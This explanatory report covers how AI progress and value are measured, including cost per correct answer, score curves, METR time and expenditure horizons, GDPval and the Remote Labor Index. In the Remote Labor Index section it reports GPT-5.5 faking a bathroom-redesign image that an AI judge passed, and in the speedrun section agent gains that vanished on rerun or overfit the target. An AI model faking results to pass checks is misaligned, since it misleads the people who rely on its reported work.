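Energy use offers a check that doesn't depend on sellers' profits. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, compares the accuracy of models on local devices with the power they use. As with cost-of-pass, dividing the energy used per attempt by the success rate gives the energy per correct answer. A device that draws 50 watts for 20 seconds uses 1,000 joules per attempt. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, it uses an average of 1,250 joules per correct answer.

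Gundlach and colleagues compare their threefold yearly gain from algorithms with the 3.1-fold gain that Saad-Falcon and colleagues found after allowing for hardware. But the 3.1-fold gain took two years, from 2023 to 2025. That is about 1.8-fold a year, which suggests much slower progress. Models that run on local devices may have improved at a different rate from the large ones that companies sell online, which would explain some of the difference.

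### Why earlier estimates were so much higher

Epoch AI had found much faster falls, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year with a median of 50-fold, using prices up to February 2025. Its researchers chose a level of performance, such as GPT-4's score on a benchmark, and fitted a trend to the price per token of the cheapest models that had reached it over time. They repeated this for many levels on six benchmarks.

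The extremes of the range differ mainly in when prices fell and for how long. The steepest trend in the data is for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, and it rests on four models:

| Model | Date | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | $6.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | $2.19 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 |

The price fell 62-fold in seven months, and the yearly rate assumes that it would have kept falling at the same pace for another five. The slowest trends are for matching the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the price fell 29-fold over 19 months, from $2.00 to $0.07. When Epoch AI used only prices from January 2024 onwards, the median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year, so the fastest trends probably reflect an unusually competitive year. Phi 4 is also a small model, and small models that match GPT-4o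 on one test may not match it at other work.

Gundlach and colleagues say their estimates are lower because they count the tokens each model uses, their data leave out the market's early years, and they include many more models. The first reason applies mostly to reasoning models, which Epoch AI excluded because they use so many tokens. For six trends among the remaining models, Epoch AI checked whether the cost of a whole test had fallen as fast as the price per token. The biggest difference was between 200-fold and 400-fold a year, which is much too small to explain a gap between 10-fold and 900-fold.

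### Prices in 2026

Cheap models have kept getting cheaper, while the most expensive ones have barely changed in price. Using data up to March 2026, Mingdeng Du sorted models into three price tiers. Prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle one. In the top tier, the trend explained only 3 per cent of the variation, so there was no steady fall. Because the tiers are partly defined by price, they make the fall look slower than it was. Once a top-tier model costs less than $5 per million tokens, it tends to count as mid-tier, and its price cut is left out of the top tier's average.

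OckBench shows how new versions of a model compared with older ones. The figures below again combine Du and colleagues' results with May 2026 prices, with both GPT models at medium effort.

| Older and newer version | Price per million output tokens | Accuracy | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | $15, then $30 | 82%, then 86% | 5.8 cents, then 16.4 |
| Kimi K2.5, K2.6 | $2.00, then $3.50 | 72.5%, then 75% | 9.5 cents, then 19.7 |
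| GLM-5, GLM-5.1 | $1.92, then $3.50 | 59.5%, then 63.5% | 14.6 cents, then 32.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 | $25 for both | 84.5%, then 83% | 85 cents, then 23 |

In three of the four pairs, the newer version was slightly more accurate and its correct answers cost at least twice as much. In the fourth, Claude Opus, the cost of a correct answer fell, entirely because the newer version wrote less. These comparisons don't show whether the price of a fixed score kept falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year in 2026, because customers could also switch to another company's model. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for instance, matched GPT-5.4's accuracy for half the price.

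Fortune (2026) reported in July that companies' AI spending had risen since 2023 even though the price of tokens had dropped 90 per cent, because companies used so many more of them. Uber used up its AI budget in four months and then capped what employees could spend, according to Tunguz (2026), an investor's blog.

Some developers have started to report how many tokens their models use. Tunguz writes that Microsoft added average token use to a model's release card in June 2026, and that the card showed the model scoring 71.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with about a third of the tokens that Claude Haiku 4.5 used. Before choosing a model, a customer can estimate the cost of a correct answer by multiplying average token use by the price per token and dividing by the success rate.

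## How ability depends on what is spent running a model

A success rate or a cost per correct answer describes a model at one level of spending, but users can often get better results by letting the model work for longer or try again. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, describes this with a score curve, s(x), where x is the money, tokens or time spent running the model and s is the score it reaches. The score can be the share of problems solved, the chance of solving one problem, or a measurement such as a program's speedup.

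### Three ways to read a score curve

Take two imaginary models with these scores on the same test:

| Spending per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 25% |
| $10 | 45% | 40% |
| $100 | 50% | 55% |
| $1,000 | 55% | 70% |

Most benchmarks report the score at a fixed budget. When $10 is spent running each model, model A scores 45 and model B scores 40. At $100, A scores 50 and B scores 55. Their scores are equal at about $32, so which model ranks higher in a single-budget test depends on whether the tester chooses a budget above or below that amount.

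Another measure is the budget a model needs to reach a fixed score, which researchers use to track how fast AI gets cheaper. Here too, the ranking depends on the score chosen. Model A needs a tenth of B's budget to reach 40 per cent, but ten times B's budget to reach 55 per cent. The measure also gives no number for a model that can't reach the chosen score.

The slope is the gain from spending more. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 5 points to A's score and 15 to B's. If a curve soon flattens, a buyer mostly needs to know its final height, but if it keeps rising, the slope matters too. Other curves instead follow a power law, in which each doubling of spending multiplies the score by the same factor.

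METR also suggests combining score and cost by assigning a dollar value to each percentage point of score. If a point is worth $1 to a buyer, the best choice is A, at about $2 per problem. If a point is worth $100, the best choice is B, at about $650 per problem.

METR doubts that new models usually just do the old work with fewer tokens, because they also reach scores that older models could hardly have reached on any budget. If using fewer tokens were the only change, each new curve of score against budget would be the old one shifted to the left, and the budget needed to reach a fixed score would capture all of the progress.

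The same comparisons can be made when a person and a model work together. In the pilot experiment behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This compares the budget needed to reach a fixed score, measured in hours of human work. Because both groups used a model, it doesn't show how much AI helps compared with working without it.

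### What larger budgets buy

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, measured score curves for 12 models on seven benchmarks (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). The main experiment used three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). Each model made five runs at every task with feedback on whether its answers were right, and five without.

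The researchers let each run use between 5 and 30 million tokens. When the text grew past 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended if it kept submitting the same one.

The table shows the average gain from raising the budget. Where published tests use a range of budgets, the gain is measured from the top of the range. The last column, calculated from the others, makes the gains comparable.

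| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
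| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues' token budgets for the two software benchmarks were less than twice those of the most generous published tests, although they describe their budgets as 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. TerminalBench scores rose only slightly, but the budget was only 1.4 times as large. Per tenfold increase in budget, the scores rose almost as steeply as those on FrontierMath, though a slope measured over such a small range is rough.

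Where the curves levelled off supports this reading. The researchers counted a curve as flat if it was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the tested range. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens on TerminalBench, but had levelled off within the usual 16,000 on HealthBench. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while later models mostly kept improving.

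The other two benchmarks test hacking, and their data come from earlier experiments with a partly different set of models. On 71 short challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off because it was stuck, and the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had levelled off after completing most of the steps.

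The FrontierMath result is the least certain because the researchers used only 12 of its problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain of 11.7 points means about 1.4 more problems solved. Newer models may also have seen some of these problems in training. Every model used tools through the same simple software, so a flat curve may reflect that software's limits.

### Second attempts and being told the answer is wrong

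Models did better on all five main benchmarks when they could submit more than one answer. The figures below are the gains from the first submission to the best result reached later in the run.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
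| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where it roughly doubled models' scores by letting them keep guessing until they were right. Outside a benchmark, nobody can tell a model that its answer to an expert question is wrong unless they already know the right answer. The scores with feedback are more realistic for software, because a programmer with a good set of automatic tests can tell a model when its code is wrong.

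Even the scores without feedback are generous, because the researchers counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, whether or not the model could have picked it out. Counting only the first or the last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Scores didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct answer kept it.

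A tester can also split a budget among several runs. Replacing one long run with ten shorter ones raised the chance of at least one success from 42 to 61 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50 to 78 per cent on HealthBench. The gains on the other three benchmarks were only 3 to 6 percentage points, probably because a tenth of the budget was often too little to finish those tasks. On FrontierMath, some of the newest models did worse with ten runs than with one. These comparisons again assume that somebody can recognise the successful run.

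### Where newer models improve

McFadyen and colleagues split the progress between model generations into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs to solve them.

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, and on four of them the newly solved tasks tended to be the harder ones. Reliability improved on five of the six. Efficiency improved on only four, and less consistently. A model that solves harder tasks might look inefficient because those tasks take more tokens, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only the tasks that every model could solve and found the same overall pattern.

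Newer models show some of their advantage only after millions of tokens, so a test with a small fixed budget may miss more of the progress with each generation. This matters most for safety tests, because a well-funded attacker can spend more than the tester allowed.

### The 50 per cent time horizon

A score of 60 per cent means little to someone who doesn't know the test. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed expressing ability in human working time instead. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate.

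METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and times those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, α sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon is always shorter, and if α is 1, it is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon.

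The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can run. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. A model does not have an even chance of completing each task near its horizon. GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each project, so a two-hour task might take much less time for someone who already knew the code.

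METR (2026) found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

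METR responded in November with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially but models lagged on the judgement tasks. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

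The human times are less certain for long tasks. In the January 2026 version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but allowing for people who tried and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate is therefore better established than any one model's horizon. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't test for the bias in the growth rate that would arise if METR had given harder tasks to stronger people.

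A time horizon compares one point on the model's score curve with the human curve. Kwa and colleagues set token limits high enough for success rates to level off. On tasks where scores are still rising after 10 million tokens, the horizon depends on the limit. METR cites a case in which the AI Security Institute had to cap models at 2.5 million tokens because they otherwise succeeded too often for the institute to calculate a horizon.

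### The expenditure horizon

METR (2026) proposed a measure in July that uses the whole curve for both sides. An agent's expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which it does at least as well as people with the same money:

expenditure horizon = the largest x for which s_agent(x) ≥ s_human(x)

The measure suits tasks on which agents improve quickly at first and then stop finding improvements, while people continue to make progress. The horizon is the point above which people, rather than agents, are better value for money.

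METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. Contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two leading contestants and asked an AI model to estimate the work behind each record. METR concluded that speeding up training by another 1 per cent took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

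METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record of about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent gains disappeared when METR reran their programs. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 per cent faster, equal to one or two human contributions. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 per cent of that gain and rejected the others, mostly because they were tricks fitted too closely to the contest's target.

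These horizons are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human work that METR estimates went into the contest. But the agents spent 70 to 90 per cent of their money on experiments, which was probably wasteful, and started from a program that already included some AI-made improvements. The Decoder notes that METR didn't test the newest models of the time, such as Fable 5 and Opus 5. The experiment also didn't test people working with AI, who might do better than either alone.

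The result depends heavily on the estimate of human costs:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold and reverses the order of the two models at the low end. METR argues that the speed-up at the crossing point is more stable, but dividing each horizon by the human cost shows that it is stable only when the human cost rises from the middle estimate. Opus 4.8's speed-up is 1.3 per cent with the middle estimate and 1.4 per cent with the highest, but it falls to 0.12 per cent with the lowest, because cheaper people overtake the agent before it has found its main improvements.

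### When AI does better at every budget

Both horizons can be measured only if people outperform the agent under some conditions. If an agent does better than people at every budget, the two score curves never cross and the expenditure horizon has no finite value. The expenditure horizon becomes unstable even before agents reach that point, because when the curves have similar slopes, a small error in either one moves the crossing a long way.

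The time horizon fails for a similar reason. If a model completes most tasks of every length, the fitted curve doesn't fall to 50 per cent anywhere in the data, and any horizon is an extrapolation. Testers can add longer tasks, but timing people on them costs more. They can't make long tasks by joining short ones either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people or agents could share the work.

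Testers could still compare what people and an agent each need to spend to reach the same score. If people need $2,500 and the agent needs $500, the ratio is five to one, and it can keep growing after the agent has overtaken people at every budget. The comparison only works for scores that people can reach. Above those, testers can only describe how the agent's score rises with spending, for example by how many dollars it needs for each further 1 per cent.

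### Is there a scale for ability?

Measuring the speed of progress requires an interval scale, not just a ranking of models. On an interval scale, one unit always means the same amount, as one degree Celsius does. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has "no good y-axis" of this kind. A model that scores 60 per cent in maths is probably better at it than one that scores 40, but not necessarily 50 per cent better.

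Progress can look steady or accelerating depending on the scale. Suppose the best model's time horizon doubles at equal intervals, from one hour to two, four and eight. Progress is accelerating when measured in hours, because the gains are one, two and four, but steady when measured in doublings. It is also steady when measured by the share of METR's tasks a model completes, which Lewis found rises by about 6 percentage points per doubling of the time horizon.

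Opus 4.5's horizon was 293 minutes and Opus 4.6's was 719. The 426-minute gain exceeds Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so taking horizon length as a literal measure of progress leads to the odd conclusion that this one update brought more progress than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5.

Lewis suggests that time horizons may grow exponentially because the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially with a task's difficulty. A model that improved in equal steps of difficulty would then have an exponentially growing horizon. But doublings of the horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier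 than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Combining many benchmarks doesn't remove the problem. Epoch AI calculates its Epoch Capabilities Index from dozens of benchmarks. The index assumes that a model's score on each one rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. On a typical curve, going from 27 to 50 per cent counts as one unit and from 50 to 88 per cent as two. Those sizes depend on the assumed curve, and other curves might fit the scores equally well. Lewis accepts that a different curve would change the broad trend very little. A bigger worry is that people design new benchmarks to separate the latest models, which can stretch the part of the scale where those models fall.

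This also matters for company policy. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that one of Anthropic's safety thresholds applies when capabilities progress twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research. METR estimated in November that capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's progress on the Epoch index had about doubled.

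A little calculus shows how far such a claim depends on the scale. Let c be one index of capability and y = f(c) another that ranks every model in the same order. Then

dy/dt = f′(c) × dc/dt

If progress on c is twice as fast in the later of two periods, the speed of progress on y changes by a factor of 2 × f′(c₂) ÷ f′(c₁), where y = f(c) and c₁ and c₂ are the levels of c in the earlier and later periods. This factor stays near two if the levels are close and f is smooth, because the two slopes are then nearly equal, but it could be almost anything if the levels are far apart. A sudden change of pace is therefore better evidence of acceleration than a difference in pace between distant years.

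That defence fails if different parts of the scale don't measure progress consistently. METR's older test suite joined a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, and Lewis points out that progress seemed to speed up in 2024 just as the best models moved from the first set to the second. The Epoch index sped up at about the same time, when many new reasoning benchmarks appeared. Those benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, so changes in the tests may have distorted both graphs, in which case their agreement wouldn't confirm the speed-up. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and a real acceleration from reasoning models would produce much the same graphs.

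Claims that progress is linear or exponential can therefore be checked only when they name the unit. Someone can check whether the time horizon on METR's software tasks doubled in seven months, but not whether AI became twice as capable. Hours and dollars are also useful because people already price work in them, and Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI's progress. But even these units don't determine what an improvement is worth. Raising a model's success rate from 90 to 99 per cent increases the number of tasks it completes by only a tenth, but it removes nine-tenths of the failures, which may make the model reliable enough to leave unsupervised.

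## How useful the finished work is

A success rate doesn't measure how much each success is worth. Economists have faced the same problem with older technologies. For lighting, the Yale economist William Nordhaus addressed it by calculating the price of light itself instead of the price of lamps or fuel.

### The price of light

The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes how Nordhaus began with experiments. He burned 9 kilograms of wood and measured the firelight with a light meter, then measured the light from a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil. The fire lasted three hours, while an eggcup of oil burned all day and more brightly. He compared them using the lumen-hour, the light that a one-lumen source gives off in an hour. A candle produces about 13 lumens, and a modern bulb almost 100 times as much. He then calculated how much light people in each period could get for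 a given amount of work.

| Source of light | What 60 hours of work paid for, as light from one modern bulb |
|---|---|
| Wood fire | 54 minutes |
| Carbon filament bulb, 1900 | 10 days |
| Tungsten bulb, 1920 | over 5 months |
| Filament bulb, 1990 | 10 years |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, early 1990s | 52 years |

The amount of light rose about 500,000-fold. Part of the gain came from the bulbs, which went from 2.6 lumens per watt for an electric bulb in 1883 to 68 for a compact fluorescent one in 1992, according to Nordhaus's figures, reproduced by Human Progress. Tracking only the price of electricity would miss that 26-fold improvement. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994), Nordhaus estimated that traditional indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the start of the 19th century.

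Even the price of light leaves out some of the benefit of better lighting. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, also count the time households saved on trimming wicks and cleaning lamps, and the evenings they could now use for reading or work.

AI chips and models use operations and electricity to produce finished work that somebody accepts. Tokens are closer to an input than to finished work, because finished work can get cheaper while the price of a token stays the same, as it did between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

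The comparison with lighting has a weak point, because finished work has no common unit like the lumen-hour. A floor plan can't replace a tax return, and somebody has to judge whether either is any good. Nordhaus faced this problem when he studied computers. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he writes that an ideal index would follow the prices of the tasks people use computers for, such as simulating flights, playing chess and sequencing DNA. He had almost no data on those prices or on how much each task mattered, so he mostly used computations per second, with calculation by hand as the starting point. On that measure, performance had improved between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times. Researchers who count operations today can likewise defend their choice on the grounds that the numbers exist and go back a long way.

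### GDPval

Two benchmarks from 2025 were designed to measure the finished work directly. One is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 44 high-earning occupations that people do mostly on a computer, drawn from the nine sectors that each make up more than 5 per cent of US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often some reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or legal document. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

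For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with a person's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, matched or beat the person 47.6 per cent of the time. The judges agreed with one another on only 71 per cent of comparisons, so taste affects the scores.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA. In June 2026 the company ranked Claude Fable 5 first, with a score of 1,932 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The score is a rating on a separate scale, not a percentage, so it doesn't show how often an expert would prefer Fable 5's work to a person's.

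GDPval leaves out physical work and work that depends on talking to colleagues, unwritten knowledge or a company's private software. Its requests are also unusually complete, whereas many office workers spend part of their day working out what a request has left unsaid. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42 per cent of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it had difficulty working out the missing details.

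### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from jobs that freelancers had already done, mostly for paying clients. They bought most of the work from professionals they recruited on Upwork, an online marketplace, and kept 240 projects, including animations, product designs, architectural plans, video games and data analysis (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the averages to 29 hours and $633.

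Three evaluators compare each AI result with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

| Published | Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
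| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2, and the July figures from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder gives Fable 5 a slightly higher score, 16.1 per cent.

Better models account for only part of the rise, because the testers also improved the setup in which the models worked. In the July tests, agents had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised each draft, and the first kept revising until the second approved the draft or the money ran out.

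At about the same time, the best models scored 47.6 per cent on GDPval and 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, another test of real work. The gap probably has more to do with the type of work than with the Remote Labor Index's longer projects. GDPval has many documents and spreadsheets, while the Remote Labor Index has a lot of video, sound and 3D design. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success on the index didn't fall as projects took people longer, so it doesn't calculate time horizons from them. When the index launched, 36 per cent of the agents' submissions were incomplete and 18 per cent had corrupted or unusable files.

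The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need conversations with the client or a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation. It also excludes back-end programming, because evaluators can't easily inspect it on the web platform they use. It counts a draft that a professional could fix in an hour as a failure, the same as an empty file.

The automation rate gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $10,000 building design. At launch, Manus completed six projects, for which freelancers had charged $1,720 out of $143,991 for the whole set. Weighting the projects by price lowers its automation rate from 2.5 per cent to 1.2 per cent.

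Mazeika and colleagues propose another measure, "autoflation", that comes close to what Nordhaus did for light. It is the fall in the price of completing all 240 projects when the buyer uses the cheapest method that works for each:

autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest successful method) ÷ (total cost using people)

In calculating autoflation, an AI result that a client would reject counts as infinitely expensive, so the buyer pays the freelancer instead. Autoflation was close to zero at launch. Unlike the automation rate, it includes the cost of running the agent, which can be substantial. In the July tests, that cost was limited to $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. The higher limit was three-quarters of what the median freelancer charged.

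### The cost of trying AI first

Neither score tells a buyer whether to use AI for a particular job. Suppose the buyer tries the AI once and has a person check the result. If it isn't good enough, a person does the job from the beginning. The buyer always pays for the attempt and the check, and pays for the human work only when the attempt fails:

expected cost = AI cost + review cost + (1 − acceptance rate) × human cost

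Suppose the AI costs $2 per task, reviewing its work costs $50, and a person charges $400 for the same task. If half the AI's results are acceptable and a person redoes the rest, the expected cost per task is 2 + 50 + 0.5 × 400, or $252. That is $148 less than hiring the person from the start.

| Change | Expected cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $252 | |
| Token bill halved | $251 | $1 |
| Tokens free | $250 | $2 |
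| Review cost halved | $227 | $25 |
| Acceptance rate raised from 50% to 60% | $212 | $40 |

In this example, a chip that halved the price of tokens would save the buyer $1. Raising the acceptance rate by one percentage point would save $4, twice the whole token bill. A buyer should therefore be willing to pay several times as much for a model that is right slightly more often.

Trying the AI first pays only if

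acceptance rate > (AI cost + review cost) ÷ human cost

which is 13 per cent here. Below that, the buyer spends more on checking bad work than the good work saves.

Patwardhan and colleagues used the same formula with figures from GDPval. On average a person's work cost $361 and an expert's review cost $86.

| Model | Share of tasks won | Human cost ÷ AI cost | Human cost ÷ cost of trying AI first |
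|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 |

GPT-4o cost about 7 cents per task, less than one five-thousandth of the cost of a person, but trying it first would have raised the total cost by 11 per cent. GPT-5 cost about ten times as much per task as GPT-4o but was better value. Its 474-fold cost advantage over a person fell to 1.18-fold once the experts' time was included.

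These figures may understate the models' usefulness, because they are calculated as if buyers reject anything worse than an expert's work. When other experts re-examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated only about 29 per cent of its results as bad or catastrophic. If a buyer accepted everything else, the acceptance rate would be about 82 per cent and the expected cost would fall from $307 to about $151. A person can also reuse parts of a rejected draft, which makes rework cheaper than starting again.

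The formula is also too generous because it leaves out mistakes that the reviewer misses. Roughly 3 per cent of GPT-5's losing results were catastrophic (harmful or dangerously wrong), or about 1.8 per cent of all tasks. If reviewers missed them all and each did $3,000 of damage, the average loss would be about $55 per task, enough to cancel the $54 saving. But people make expensive mistakes too, and the comparison doesn't count those either.

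### When the price of tokens matters most

Token prices matter much more when an agent works for a long time on one job. In the $400 example, once the AI costs more than $80, halving that cost saves more than raising the acceptance rate by ten percentage points. The budgets in the Remote Labor Index are in this range. If an agent spent the full $150 and checking were free, it would need to succeed 24 per cent of the time to be worth trying on an average project of $633. Fable 5's 15.8 per cent is too low, but Fable 5.2's 41.3 per cent would be enough if it spent no more than that $150. On the median project of $200, an agent that spent the same amount would have to succeed 75 per cent of the time.

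Cheap automatic checking also changes the result. A programmer with thorough tests, or a mathematician with a proof checker, can let the AI keep trying until something passes. If attempts are independent, the expected cost is

(AI cost + checking cost) ÷ acceptance rate

which is cost-of-pass with the checking included. With $2 of tokens, 10 cents of checking and a success rate of 50 per cent, finished work costs $4.20 instead of $252. Halving the token price now cuts the total to $2.20, almost in half, so faster chips and cheaper tokens benefit the buyer nearly in full.

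This works only if the automatic check is reliable. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models, but it passed far too much work from newer ones. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3 per cent. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8 and 8.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and a judge could discover this only by opening the crude 3D model that the picture was supposed to come from.

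### Trials with software developers

Benchmarks can't show directly how much more people get done with AI at work, because people choose their own tasks and mix AI with their own effort. METR tested this in early 2025 with a randomised trial. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 jobs they needed to do on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Jobs took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer (METR, 2026). The programmers believed AI had made them faster, misjudging its effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

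The trial covered a small group in unusual conditions, with tools that agents have since surpassed. METR began a larger one in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had also been in the first trial, tasks now took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

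METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join for this reason, and METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20.

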